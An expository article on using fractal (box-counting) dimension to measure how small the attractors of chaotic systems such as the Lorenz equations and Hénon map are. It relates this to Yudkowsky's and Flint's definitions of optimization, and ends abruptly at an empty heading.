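# Fractal dimension and natural measure as measures of how small a chaotic target is

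## Chaotic attractors and bits of optimization

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a fixed rule for how each state changes over time. Many such systems approach the same small set of states, and then stay near it, almost wherever they start. This set is called the attractor. For a pendulum with friction, it is the state of rest at the bottom of the swing. In a chaotic system, the attractor is an intricate set on which the system keeps moving without ever repeating itself. Its fractal dimension describes how quickly the number of small boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink. Its natural measure is the share of time that typical trajectories spend in each part of it.

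Fractal dimension and natural measure come from dynamical systems theory, but they are relevant to agent foundations, the field that looks for exact definitions of goals, agents and optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed measuring optimization in bits, according to how small a target a process hits. A chaotic attractor is a target that a system hits reliably, so it should have a number of bits too. However, most chaotic attractors have zero volume, so a count based on volume would be infinite.

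### Two chaotic systems

The state space of a system is the set of all states it can be in. Its number of dimensions, d, is the number of quantities needed to specify a state. A trajectory is the path the system takes through state space from a given starting state. Two small systems, one in continuous time and one in discrete steps, serve as examples from here on.

The Lorenz equations, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid, have three variables, so d = 3:

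dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

The usual parameter values are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The equations have three fixed points, where all three rates of change are zero. One is the origin, and the other two are at x = y ≈ ±8.49, z = 27. The tutorial *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) gives a stability condition showing that the outer two attract nearby states only when ρ is below about 24.7, and at ρ = 28 all three points are unstable. In the tutorial's example, a trajectory starts a billionth of a unit from the origin along each axis. It moves away from the origin and converges to the Lorenz attractor, a set with two lobes. It circles one lobe for a while, then crosses to the other, and never settles.

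The Hénon map has two variables, so d = 2, and it moves in steps:

(x, y) → (1 + y − ax², bx), with a = 1.4 and b = 0.3

According to *Basins of Attraction* (2025), Michel Hénon introduced the Hénon map as a simplified version of a Poincaré section of the Lorenz model. A Poincaré section records the points where a trajectory crosses a chosen surface. From (0, 0), the state goes to (1, 0), then to (−0.4, 0.3), then to about (1.08, −0.12), and after many steps the points trace out a thin, curved, many-layered band. From (2, 0), the state goes to (−4.6, 0.6), then to about (−28, −1.4), then to a point with x of about −1,100, and the trajectory runs off to infinity.

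### Attractor, basin and volume

Benedicks, in *Non Uniformly Hyperbolic Dynamics*, defines an attractor of a map without requiring chaos. The definition starts with an open region U of state space that one application of the map carries, edge included, inside U. Each further application carries it further inside, so the images are nested. The attractor is the set of points common to all these images. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states whose trajectories eventually enter U and therefore approach the attractor.

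For the Hénon map, (0, 0) lies in the basin and (2, 0) does not. Escape to infinity is commonly counted as another outcome with its own basin, as in *Basins of Attraction*, and at some other parameter values the border between that basin and the basin of a chaotic attractor is itself a fractal. The Lorenz basin is much larger. Hartl (2003), in *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations*, writes that every starting state except the origin tends to the attractor. Strictly, the two outer fixed points also fail to, since they stay where they are, as do the states on a curve leading into each of them. These exceptions have no volume, so a starting state drawn at random from any region with positive volume misses them with probability one.

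Volume here means Lebesgue measure, which extends ordinary length, area and volume to irregular sets. In a plane, such as the state space of the Hénon map, it means area. A set has zero volume if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. A curve in space and a finite collection of points both have zero volume.

Benedicks cites Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor is chaotic, but the Hénon attractor has not been proved chaotic at its classical parameters, a = 1.4 and b = 0.3. Hénon proved that his map has an attractor there, and his computer experiments showed sensitive dependence on the starting state, but in principle the attractor could still be a very long periodic cycle. Benedicks and Lennart Carleson later proved that chaotic attractors exist for small b and a sizeable set of values of a. *The pruning front conjecture, folding patterns and classification of Hénon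 maps* (2023) makes explicit that those values lie near a = 2, some way from Hénon's own. Galias and Tucker, in *Is the Hénon attractor chaotic?*, then found stable cycles of low period at parameter values extremely close to the classical ones. They conclude that even if the classical attractor were such a cycle, computing trajectories could not in practice establish it. The figures below for the Hénon map therefore describe the computed trajectories, on the working assumption that the attractor is chaotic.

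### Lyapunov exponents

What makes a system chaotic is that trajectories from almost identical states separate exponentially fast. Lyapunov exponents are the rates of this separation, one for each dimension of the state space. Hartl's way to picture them is to follow a tiny ball of starting states. As time passes the dynamics stretch the ball in some directions and squeeze it in others, so that it becomes an ellipsoid. If r_i(t) is the length of the i-th axis relative to the radius of the original ball, then over long times

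r_i(t) ≈ e^(λ_i t), or λ_i ≈ ln r_i(t) / t

and λ_i is the i-th Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that neighbouring states move apart in that direction, and a negative one that they move together.

The ball has to be infinitesimal for this to work. Two trajectories on a bounded attractor can never be further apart than the attractor is wide, so a finite separation eventually stops growing, and its logarithm divided by the elapsed time then tends to zero. Hartl avoids this either by shrinking the separation whenever it grows too large and adding up the growth, or by following the linearized equations of motion, in which the separation can grow without limit.

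Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, computed the exponents of both systems at the standard parameter values:

| System | Lyapunov exponents | Sum | Factor by which a small volume changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.906, 0, −14.572 | −13.667 | about 0.0000012 per unit of time |
| Hénon | 0.419, −1.623 | −1.204 | 0.3 per step |

The last column follows from the sum of the exponents, because the volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its axes. The sum also provides a check on the numerical work, because the equations fix the rate at which volume contracts. The exponents must sum to −(σ + 1 + β) = −41/3 ≈ −13.667 for Lorenz and to ln b = ln 0.3 ≈ −1.204 for Hénon, and both sums agree with these values. Caltech sets the Hénon check on its course page about the map. Hartl separately averaged over 50 random initial balls for Lorenz and got exponents of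 0.9053 and −14.5720, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0004, and a middle exponent of nearly zero.

One exponent is zero because, in any chaotic system in continuous time, neighbouring states along the direction of motion neither separate nor converge on average. Two such states are on the same trajectory, so one follows the other. The positive exponent limits how far ahead we can predict. At a rate of 0.906, two Lorenz states that start a hundred-millionth of a unit apart are about a hundredth of a unit apart after some 15 units of time.

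These exponents use the natural logarithm, as is common. Some authors, including Alan Wolf and his colleagues, whose algorithm Sprott adapted, use base 2. Dividing a natural-log exponent by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to base 2.

### Yudkowsky's count of bits

Yudkowsky's measure needs two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite list can be a simple count. One takes the outcome that actually occurred, finds the share of the whole space that is at least as good, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

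bits(x) = −log₂ [ measure of the outcomes at least as good as x / measure of all outcomes ]

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a process achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would count as 3 bits and the worst as 0. Each further bit halves the target, so an outcome in the top millionth counts as about 20 bits.

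When there are infinitely many outcomes, we need a probability distribution instead of a count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if nobody acted or if the agent took some standard action. An outcome then scores two bits if the default chance of doing at least as well was one in four. This fits Yudkowsky's interpretation of the number of bits as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimization process. The general term for such a distribution is a reference measure.

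The choice of reference measure matters. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is nearly the entire problem, since a taco is likely to turn up in Berkeley but not in a desert. The same problem arises for an attractor. The Lorenz basin has no uniform probability distribution, the seemingly natural reference measure, because it is nearly all of three-dimensional space and so has infinite volume. The starting states have to be restricted to a bounded box, and the number of bits then depends on the box. Doubling its sides multiplies its volume by eight and adds 3 bits to any target of fixed, positive volume.

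### Flint's optimizing systems

While Yudkowsky considers how improbable an outcome was, Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers how a whole system behaves. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any state in a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target states, despite perturbations along the way. The definition does not require a separate engine or mind to do the optimizing. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, though weakly. A closed site where builders have the materials to build a house also qualifies, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, because if one is nudged a few inches, they will probably come to rest somewhere quite different.

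Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate with another number in the basin while the program runs, it still arrives at the same answer. Flint takes the basin to be every number that the machine can represent, which is too large. With his step size of 0.001, a start at −1 leads to −√2 instead, and a start at 100 makes the estimates grow without limit, much as the Hénon map does from (2, 0). The definition still works with a smaller basin, but one has to find where the basin ends before comparing the target's size with it.

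Flint notes that his "optimizing system" is known in dynamical systems theory as a system with one or more attractors. A later reviewer of the essay argued that the definition simply is the standard notion of an attractor, and that the clause about perturbations is redundant because a perturbation that leaves the state inside the basin cannot stop it from approaching the target. This is true of perturbations to the state but not of perturbations to the rule. The results of Galias and Tucker suggest that a tiny change in a or b could replace the Hénon map's chaotic attractor with a short cycle, so the map's robustness depends on whether changes to its parameters count as perturbations. Flint allows for this when he asks along how many dimensions, and by how much, one can perturb a system before its tendency changes.

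A chaotic attractor fits the definition in an unusual way. A state pushed off the Lorenz attractor returns to it, but not to the path it would otherwise have taken. Flint allows for targets with many members, such as a valley with several low points, where a push may change which one the ball reaches. The Lorenz system differs in that it keeps moving among the members of its target set forever. Yudkowsky remarks in his essay that describing a system in terms of optimization works better than explaining its mechanics when we cannot predict the interim steps in detail but can still predict "a narrow final outcome". This applies to the Lorenz system, because we cannot predict its exact state more than a few dozen time units ahead but can safely predict that it will be on or near the attractor.

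Flint himself says that he looks mainly at robustness, whereas Yudkowsky looks at the improbability of the final configuration. An outcome can be improbable without being robust, as when a dart lands in the bullseye by luck but has no tendency to return to it. It can also be robust without being very improbable, since a system that always ends up in a region covering more than half of its basin achieves less than one bit of optimization. The reviewer also noted that improbability comes in degrees, whereas a system either arrives in a given set or does not.

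A simple ranking that appears in neither essay combines the two approaches. It ranks all states on the attractor equally and above every other state. Yudkowsky's formula then gives the bits for reaching the attractor as minus the base-2 logarithm of its share of the reference measure. If the attractor filled a thousandth of the region of possible starting states, reaching it would be worth about 10 bits. Flint's definition supplies the target set and the guarantee that the system reaches it, but it requires only that the set be small and gives no unit for smallness. To count the bits for the Lorenz attractor and others like it, we therefore need to know how small they are.

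## Why a target of zero volume gets infinitely many bits

If the reference measure is volume, a target with zero volume has a share of zero, and Yudkowsky's formula gives it infinitely many bits. The Lorenz and Hénon attractors have zero volume, which can be proved in a few lines. For some others the proof is harder, and a few attractors have positive volume.

### Systems that shrink every volume

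One step of the Hénon map shrinks any region to 0.3 of its area, wherever the region lies, because the matrix of the map's partial derivatives has determinant −b at every state. Let V be the area of the attractor, which is finite because the attractor is bounded. The map carries the attractor exactly onto itself. This follows from the definition of the attractor as the set of points common to all the nested images of U, since one more application of the map only drops the largest image from the list. After one step the attractor therefore has area 0.3V, but it is still the same set, with area V:

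V = 0.3V

Zero is the only finite number that satisfies this equation.

The Lorenz equations also change volume at the same rate everywhere, −(σ + 1 + β) ≈ −13.67, because the partial derivatives of dx/dt, dy/dt and dz/dt with respect to x, y and z are −σ, −1 and −β. If the Lorenz attractor has volume V, then V = e^(−13.67t) V for every time t, so V must again be zero.

The proof requires V to be finite, because an infinite V also satisfies the equation. The Hénon map has an inverse, so it also maps the basin onto itself. The basin contains an open region, so its area is positive and must therefore be infinite, like the volume of the Lorenz basin. A uniform reference measure therefore needs a bounded region here too.

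The proof does not use chaos, so it applies equally to a stable fixed point or a stable cycle of either system at other parameter values. It also shows that the classical Hénon attractor has zero area, whether or not it is chaotic.

### Hyperbolic attractors

Many systems shrink volume in some places and expand it in others, so there is no single factor to put in the equation. Bowen and Ruelle (1975), in *The Ergodic Theory of Axiom A Flows*, gave another argument that hyperbolic attractors can have zero volume. At each state in a hyperbolic set, distances shrink along some directions and stretch along others, with the same minimum rates everywhere on the set. In continuous time there is also the direction of motion. Bowen and Ruelle assume that the state space has finite volume, that the system's rule has continuous second derivatives, and that all recurrent motion takes place on hyperbolic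 sets, each with a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every point in it. They conclude that if such a set has positive volume, it fills an entire connected piece of the state space, so an attractor that leaves any part of its piece empty has zero volume.

Their proof first considers a hyperbolic set that is not an attractor. Of the states that stay within a small distance of the set up to some time T, at least a fraction d, measured by volume, moves away in the next stretch of time. Both d and the length of the stretch are the same for every T. Each stretch leaves at most a fraction 1 − d of the remaining volume near the set, so no positive volume stays there forever. A hyperbolic set that attracts a positive volume of states must therefore be an attractor.

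Now suppose that a hyperbolic set itself has positive volume. Because its states stay on it forever, both forwards and backwards in time, the set must then be an attractor of both the system and the same system run in reverse. Every state close to the set therefore approaches it backwards in time, and an attractor contains every state that does so. The set thus contains all the states close to it, which is possible only if it fills its whole piece of the state space.

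Alves and Pinheiro, in *Topological structure of (partially) hyperbolic sets with positive volume*, later reached the same conclusion for slightly less smooth maps, without assuming that the set contains every trajectory that stays near it. Neither result covers the Lorenz attractor, which contains the fixed point at the origin and is not hyperbolic in this sense, so the argument to use there is uniform contraction.

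### Why smoothness matters

The continuous second derivatives are essential. A horseshoe is the set of states that stay forever inside a square while a map repeatedly stretches the square, folds it and lays it back across itself. It is a Cantor set, which has uncountably many points but gaps everywhere. Dettmann (2018), in *Applied Dynamical Systems*, gives the standard example on a line, made by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds a length of (2/3)^n is left, so the final set has zero length.

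A Cantor set can also have positive length. If the first gap has length 1/4, the next two have length 1/16 each, the next four 1/64 each, and so on, the gaps add up to 1/2, and the remaining points form a Cantor set of length 1/2.

When a map has continuous second derivatives, a small piece of a horseshoe is a nearly undistorted copy of a large piece. The gaps take up about the same share at every scale, as in the middle-thirds set, so the horseshoe has zero area. When only the first derivatives are continuous, the gaps' share can shrink quickly at smaller scales. Bowen used this in 1975 to construct a horseshoe with positive area. He points out in his lecture notes that such a horseshoe attracts a positive volume of states without being an attractor, which cannot happen under the assumptions of the 1975 theorem.

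*Saturation of Generalized Partially Hyperbolic Attractors* (2014) modifies a Poincaré section of a geometric model of the Lorenz system to obtain a map, again with only continuous first derivatives, whose horseshoe-like attractor has positive volume. The paper also proves that such attractors are exceptional, because horseshoe-like attractors of this kind have zero volume for generic maps with continuous first derivatives, meaning typical ones in a topological sense.

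### Attractors that fill their space

Other chaotic attractors have positive volume because their trajectories spread over the whole available space. The simplest example is the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), a one-variable model from population biology. At r = 4, the trajectory of almost every starting state between 0 and 1 comes arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. The map stretches most short intervals and folds them back over one another, so the equation that forced V to be zero has no counterpart here. Michael Jakobson proved in 1981 that this kind of chaos is common, in the sense that the values of r at which trajectories spread over intervals with a density form a set of positive length.

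In two dimensions the corresponding example is the map (x, y) → (2x + y, x + y), which keeps only the fractional part of each coordinate. Its state space is a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. Each step multiplies distances by about 2.618 in one direction and 0.382 in another, so areas stay the same and the chaos occupies the whole torus. Maps like this one, which are hyperbolic on their entire state space, are called Anosov maps after the mathematician Dmitri Anosov. Bowen and Ruelle's theorem leaves this case open.

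Bowen shows that most Anosov maps with continuous second derivatives leave no distribution with a density unchanged. Typical trajectories still visit every region of the space, but they visit some regions far more often than others.

With less smoothness, it becomes unclear which set is the target. *Anosov diffeomorphism with a horseshoe that attracts almost any point* (2018) presents an Anosov map of the torus, with continuous first derivatives only, under which almost every trajectory ends up spending its time on a horseshoe of zero area. Some trajectories still come close to every point of the torus. Reaching the target is worth 0 bits if the target is the set common to all the nested images, which is the whole torus, and infinitely many bits if it is the zero-area set where almost all trajectories end up.

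Zero volume does not imply chaos either. As r increases from 3 in the logistic map, the attractor is a cycle of two states, then four, then eight, until the doublings accumulate at r ≈ 3.57. The attractor at that point is a Cantor set of zero length, but it is not chaotic, because its Lyapunov exponent is zero and neighbouring trajectories do not separate exponentially.

### The argument for infinity

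The infinite count follows from four premises:

1. Yudkowsky's formula gives the number of bits.
2. All states on the attractor rank equally, and above every other state.
3. The reference measure is uniform volume on a bounded region that contains the attractor.
4. The attractor has zero volume.

The only states at least as good as a state on the attractor are those on the attractor, which has zero volume, so their share of the total volume is zero. The number of bits is minus the logarithm of this share. It grows without limit as the share approaches zero, and is infinite when the share is zero.

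The third premise is stronger than necessary, because any distribution that has a density gives zero probability to every set of zero volume. The target therefore still gets infinitely many bits if we change the size of the region or replace the uniform distribution with another smooth one, such as a bell curve centred on the attractor.

The formula gives the following counts for the attractors above, when the reference is uniform volume on a bounded region, or on the whole space where that is finite:

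| Attractor | Chaotic? | Share of the reference | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum at rest | no | 0 | infinite |
| A stable cycle | no | 0 | infinite |
| Logistic map at r ≈ 3.57 | no | 0 | infinite |
| Hénon | apparently | 0 | infinite |
| Lorenz | yes | 0 | infinite |
| Logistic map at r = 3.9 | apparently | about 0.88 | about 0.18 |
| Logistic map at r = 4 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Torus map | yes | 1 | 0 |

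At r = 3.9, every trajectory that starts between 0 and 1 enters the interval from about 0.095 to 0.975. The count relies on the attractor filling this interval, as it appears to in computations.

The main problem is that all targets of zero volume tie at infinitely many bits. A pendulum at rest has reached a single state, whereas the Lorenz system keeps moving among an uncountable set of states dozens of units across. The pendulum's target is clearly more specific, but both counts are infinite. The origin is also a point of the Lorenz attractor, so confining a system to the origin is stricter than confining it to the attractor, but the formula gives the same result for both.

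### Whether an exact hit is infinitely surprising

One response is to accept the infinity. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, treats the number of bits as a measure of surprise at finding a state ranked so high. A commenter asked him about events that happen despite having probability zero, such as drawing one particular real number between 0 and 1. Altair replied that almost every such outcome still gets a finite number of bits, because the formula includes all outcomes that are at least as good. If lower numbers are better, drawing 0.25 earns 2 bits, because 1/4 of the range is at least as good. The only exception is drawing exactly 0, which, he wrote, "would actually be infinitely surprising".

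An infinite count is a good answer for a number drawn at random, as in Altair's example, because an exact 0 has probability zero, so the infinite count never comes up. With attractors it normally does, because systems reliably go to them. Under Bowen and Ruelle's assumptions, almost every starting state lies in the basin of some attractor, and that attractor has zero volume unless it fills its piece of the space.

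Infinite surprise also conflicts with other uses of the measure. Yudkowsky argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them. A pendulum at rest would then be conclusive evidence of optimization, which no further observation could strengthen or weaken. Altair defines the optimization between two states as the difference between their bit counts. If we rank the origin above the rest of the Lorenz attractor, the optimization in moving from the attractor to the origin is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. We can therefore consistently assign infinitely many bits to a single event, but then we can't compare targets or measure progress from one to the next.

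### Whether the system ever arrives

Another response is that the system never reaches the infinite count, because it only approaches the attractor. This is true of the Hénon map. Its inverse maps the attractor onto itself, so a state on the attractor can only have come from another state on the attractor, and a trajectory that starts outside the attractor never reaches it. The same is true of the Lorenz system, because two different trajectories can never merge.

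However, the ranking in the second premise then produces the opposite absurdity. A state a billionth of a unit from the attractor ranks equally with every other state off the attractor. Every state in the region is therefore at least as good, so the share of such states is one and the bit count is zero. The Lorenz system would get zero bits at all times, however close it came to the attractor.

We can avoid an infinite bit count by ranking states by their distance from the attractor. The states at least as close as the current one have positive volume, so the count is finite. But it grows without limit as the system approaches the attractor, so its value depends on when we stop, and it measures how far the approach has gone rather than the size of the target.

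Some systems do reach their target exactly. The logistic map at r = 2.5 has a stable fixed point at 0.6, and a start at exactly 0.4 reaches it in one step, since 2.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. A start drawn at random does this with probability zero. Computer programs reach their targets much more often, because a computer has only finitely many states. If Flint's square-root program stored its estimate as a 64-bit number and we gave every bit pattern equal weight, a target of a single value would get 64 bits, the most any target could get.

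### Different meanings of "smaller"

Flint's definition requires a target set smaller than the basin, and on a continuous space "smaller" has several meanings. The weakest is that the target is a proper subset of the basin. A target that omits a single state would meet this standard, and the standard doesn't measure how much smaller the target is.

Counting states does not work either. DragonGod's *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* considers an algorithm that starts from any positive number and converges to a neighbourhood of a square root. The neighbourhood contains as many numbers as there are positive numbers. For example, x → 1.41 + 0.01 · x/(1 + x) pairs every positive number with exactly one number between 1.41 and 1.42. The algorithm has clearly done some optimization, yet its target has as many states as its basin. The Lorenz attractor likewise has as many points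 as all of three-dimensional space.

DragonGod concludes that the relevant measure of size is probability. A basin could have more states than its target and still be less probable, in which case reaching the target would be unremarkable because it was already likely. DragonGod thinks people who call a target smaller than its basin are tacitly assuming a uniform distribution.

DragonGod's argument is right as far as it goes, and Yudkowsky's formula already includes it, because the formula requires a measure on the outcomes. The argument solves the square-root example because a neighbourhood of the root has positive length, so any distribution with a positive density there gives it a finite number of bits. The exact square root would still have probability zero under such a distribution, and so would the Lorenz attractor. Moving from volume to probability removes the infinity only if the distribution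 gives the attractor positive probability, and DragonGod does not say which distribution to use.

### Changing the coordinates

A more radical objection is that a target's narrowness depends on how we describe the space. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides of up to one metre, and the target is a side of at most half a metre. If the reference is uniform over side lengths, the target has a share of 1/2 and gets 1 bit. If it is uniform over areas, the same target is an area of at most a quarter of a square metre, so it has a share of 1/4 and gets 2 bits.

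Commenters raised a version of this point under Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008). Shane Legg argued that the target's size relative to the space is not enough to characterize an optimizer, because a tiny target is trivial to find when a smooth slope leads to it. When another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing targets, Legg replied that whoever made the conversion would already have solved the problem. A third commenter, anon15, observed that such a conversion amounts to choosing a different measure on the original space.

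The infinite count is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates than finite counts are. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can change the volume of a set, but a set of zero volume still has zero volume afterwards. For example, a target side of exactly half a metre has a share of zero whether we measure sides or areas. Dependence on coordinates is a good reason to distrust a claim that a target is worth precisely 2 bits, but a smooth change of this kind cannot make an infinite count finite.

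However, a change of coordinates that is continuous but not smooth can give a target of zero volume a positive volume. Let c(x) be the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 across the unit interval but is constant on every gap of the middle-thirds Cantor set. In the new coordinate u = (x + c(x))/2, each gap has half its old length. The total length of the gaps falls from 1 to 1/2, so the Cantor set now has length 1/2 and gets one bit instead of infinitely many.

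Horseshoes show that whether an invariant set has zero volume depends on how we choose to measure distance and volume, as well as on the motion itself. Alves and Pinheiro describe horseshoes as Cantor sets that are equivalent, as dynamical systems, to a space of sequences of symbols. Bowen's horseshoe, which has positive area, is therefore the same system as an ordinary horseshoe with the same number of folds and zero area, up to a continuous relabelling of the states. The Lorenz equations are written in the variables x, y and z, so ordinary volume is a natural choice for them, though not the only one.

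### The choice of reference measure

All of these objections concern the third premise. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes the reference as a prior measure representing "the unoptimized probabilities". It is unclear what "unoptimized" means for a system that runs by itself, and the possible answers give very different bit counts.

If the reference distribution describes what would happen without any intervention, like the default distribution in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the natural candidate for the Lorenz system is its own long-run behaviour. In the limit, all of that distribution's weight lies on the attractor, so the attractor's share is one and reaching it is worth 0 bits. This is a reasonable result if we are asking whether someone has optimized the system, but it doesn't measure how much the dynamics narrow down the state.

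To measure the narrowing, we need a reference that leaves out the dynamics. Altair discusses the same issue with space probes that land on a planet under thick cloud and roll to the bottoms of craters. Once we know about the craters, it is no surprise that the probes end up there. The outcome is remarkable when compared with other landscapes on which a probe would stay roughly where it landed. For the Lorenz system, the analogous reference is the distribution of starting states, which is where the system would be if nothing moved it. A uniform distribution on a box of starting states is one such reference, and this is the best justification for the third premise.

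It does not determine the box. Altair acknowledges the same freedom in his example of a rocket that returns samples to Earth. One could take a uniform distribution over the space between the two planets, over all outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or over the orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. He writes that there is not always an objective way to choose. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* added that enlarging the space often makes a problem no harder. For example, considering programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one makes it neither easier nor harder to compress the human genome, but it increases the number of bits.

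Another proposal in those comments was to use a Solomonoff prior, which weights each possibility by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, halving the weight for every extra bit. The commenter wanted it for comparing optimizers across a class of problems. Applying it to states would remove the infinity, because the point (0, 0, 0) has a very short description and lies on the Lorenz attractor. The attractor would then get only a few bits. But that figure would reflect one easily described point, and nearly all the other states on the attractor would have no weight, since most real numbers have no finite description.

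If a reference gives the attractor a share w, the attractor is worth −log₂ w bits. A mixture that puts half its weight on the attractor and spreads the other half over a box gives 1 bit, and one that puts 1/1,024 on the attractor gives 10. Adding weight to the attractor by hand doesn't solve the problem, because without an independent reason for the value of w, we can get any number of bits we like.

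The alternative is to keep a smooth reference and enlarge the target slightly. Every measurement has finite precision, so if an instrument cannot tell apart states closer than a distance ε, we can count every state within ε of the attractor as a hit. The target then has positive volume and a finite number of bits, which depends on ε. This works whether or not physical reality itself has finite precision. The commenter who questioned Altair about events of probability zero suspected that it does, in which case infinite counts would never arise, but Altair's impression was that most physicists believe the opposite.

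## Box-counting dimension: bits at a chosen resolution

Counting every state within ε of the target as a hit makes the number of bits finite, but the result depends on ε. For a single point in three dimensions, halving ε divides the volume of the enlarged target by eight and adds three bits. For a flat surface, it halves the volume and adds one bit. For a chaotic attractor, the number of bits added is usually not a whole number and depends on the attractor's box-counting dimension.

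### Counting boxes

Divide the state space into a grid of cubes with side ε, and let N(ε) be the number of cubes that contain part of a given set. For a single point, N(ε) stays at 1 however small the cubes are. For a curve, halving ε roughly doubles N(ε), and for a surface it roughly quadruples it. If N(ε) grows like (1/ε)^D0, the exponent D0 is the box-counting dimension:

D0 = limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε → 0

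Falconer (2003), in *Alternative definitions of dimension*, shows that the result is the same if N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set, or the largest number of non-overlapping balls of radius ε with centres in it. These counts differ only by bounded factors. In three dimensions, any set no wider than ε fits inside 27 grid cubes of side ε. A factor of at most 27 changes log N(ε) by at most a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. For some sets the ratio log N(ε)/log(1/ε) has no limit, and Falconer then gives a lower and an upper dimension.

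The middle-thirds Cantor set shows how the calculation works. After k rounds of removing middle thirds, 2^k intervals of length 3^−k remain. They cover the set, so 2^k intervals of that length are enough. They are also necessary, up to a bounded factor, because the gaps between the remaining intervals are at least 3^−k long. Any shorter interval can touch only one of them, and each contains points of the set. The dimension is therefore

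D0 = ln 2^k / ln 3^k = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.631

Dettmann gives a shorter way to calculate the dimension of sets made of scaled copies of themselves. The Cantor set consists of two copies at one third of the size, so D0 solves 2 · (1/3)^D0 = 1. The Cantor set has zero length, as does a finite set of points, but its dimension is between the points' dimension of 0 and the interval's dimension of 1.

### From boxes to bits

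The number of boxes also determines the volume of the ε-neighbourhood, the set of all states within ε of the target. Falconer proves this with two of the ways of counting. Suppose that N balls of radius ε cover the set. Every state in the neighbourhood then lies within 2ε of the centre of one of these balls, so N balls of radius 2ε cover the neighbourhood. Its volume is at most N · c · (2ε)^d, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Now suppose that N′ non-overlapping balls of radius ε have their centres in the set. They all lie inside the neighbourhood, so its volume is at least N′ · c · ε^d. Since N and N′ both grow like (1/ε)^D0, the volume scales as

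volume of the ε-neighbourhood ≈ M · ε^(d − D0)

The exponent d − D0 is the codimension of the set. The factor M depends on the set's shape and extent.

We can substitute this volume into Yudkowsky's formula. If the reference measure is uniform on a region of volume W, and all states within ε of the target rank equally and above the rest, then

bits(ε) = (d − D0) · log₂(1/ε) + log₂(W/M)

Falconer's theorem gives the scaling of the volume, and the bit count follows by arithmetic. The theorem guarantees only that bits(ε) divided by log₂(1/ε) tends to d − D0 as ε shrinks. The second term approaches a constant only if M converges.

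If the region is a unit cube, we know each coordinate to log₂(1/ε) binary digits. The codimension is therefore the number of bits the target gains per binary digit of resolution. A point in three dimensions gains 3 bits per digit, and the Cantor set on a line gains about 0.37. An attractor that fills the region has codimension 0 and gains no bits, which agrees with the 0 bits for the torus map.

The number of bits still goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, but it grows faster for a target of lower dimension, so zero-volume targets of different dimension can now be told apart.

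### Fixed points, cycles and chaotic attractors

Suppose the reference region is a three-dimensional cube and ε is 2^−10, or 1/1,024, of its side. The grid then has 2^30 cells, just over a billion. If we leave out the constant, the number of bits is 30 minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the target occupies.

A stable fixed point occupies one cell and gets 30 bits. A limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach, occupies about 2^10 cells and gets 20 bits. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, estimated from its Lyapunov exponents, so it occupies about 2^20.6 cells and gets 9.4 bits. The table also includes a system with two rhythms whose periods have no common multiple, so its trajectories wind around a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, without ever closing up.

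| Attractor in three dimensions | D0 | Codimension | Cells occupied at ε = 2^−10 | Bits at ε = 2^−10 | Bits at ε = 2^−20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Limit cycle | 1 | 2 | about 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Surface of a torus | 2 | 1 | about 1 million | 10 | 20 |
| Lorenz attractor | about 2.06 | about 0.94 | about 1.6 million | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| Attractor that fills the cube | 3 | 0 | about 1.1 billion | 0 | 0 |

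By this measure, the Lorenz attractor is almost as small a target as a smooth surface. The difference is 0.06 bits per binary digit of resolution, or about 0.6 bits at ε = 2^−10. For a cube 50 units wide, which is about enough to hold the attractor, this ε is about 0.05 units.

We can now compare targets whose values were previously all infinite. Altair's measure was undefined for the move from the Lorenz attractor to the origin, but at ε = 2^−10 the move adds 30 − 9.4 = 20.6 bits. This difference does not depend on the size of the reference region if ε is fixed in absolute units, because enlarging the region adds the same number of bits to every target in it.

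The difference depends on ε, which the formula doesn't specify, although in a noisy system the noise sets a natural lower limit on ε.

Finite sets of points all have dimension 0, but the bit count distinguishes sets of different sizes. At ε = 2^−10, a system that may end up at any of eight fixed points gets 27 bits, compared with 30 for a single fixed point. Each period doubling in the logistic map lowers the count by about one bit, provided ε is small enough to separate the points of the cycle.

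This also helps if the classical Hénon attractor turns out to be a very long cycle. Its dimension would then be 0, but at any resolution too coarse to separate the points of the cycle, it would occupy the same cells as the chaotic attractor it appears to be and get the same number of bits.

### The constant

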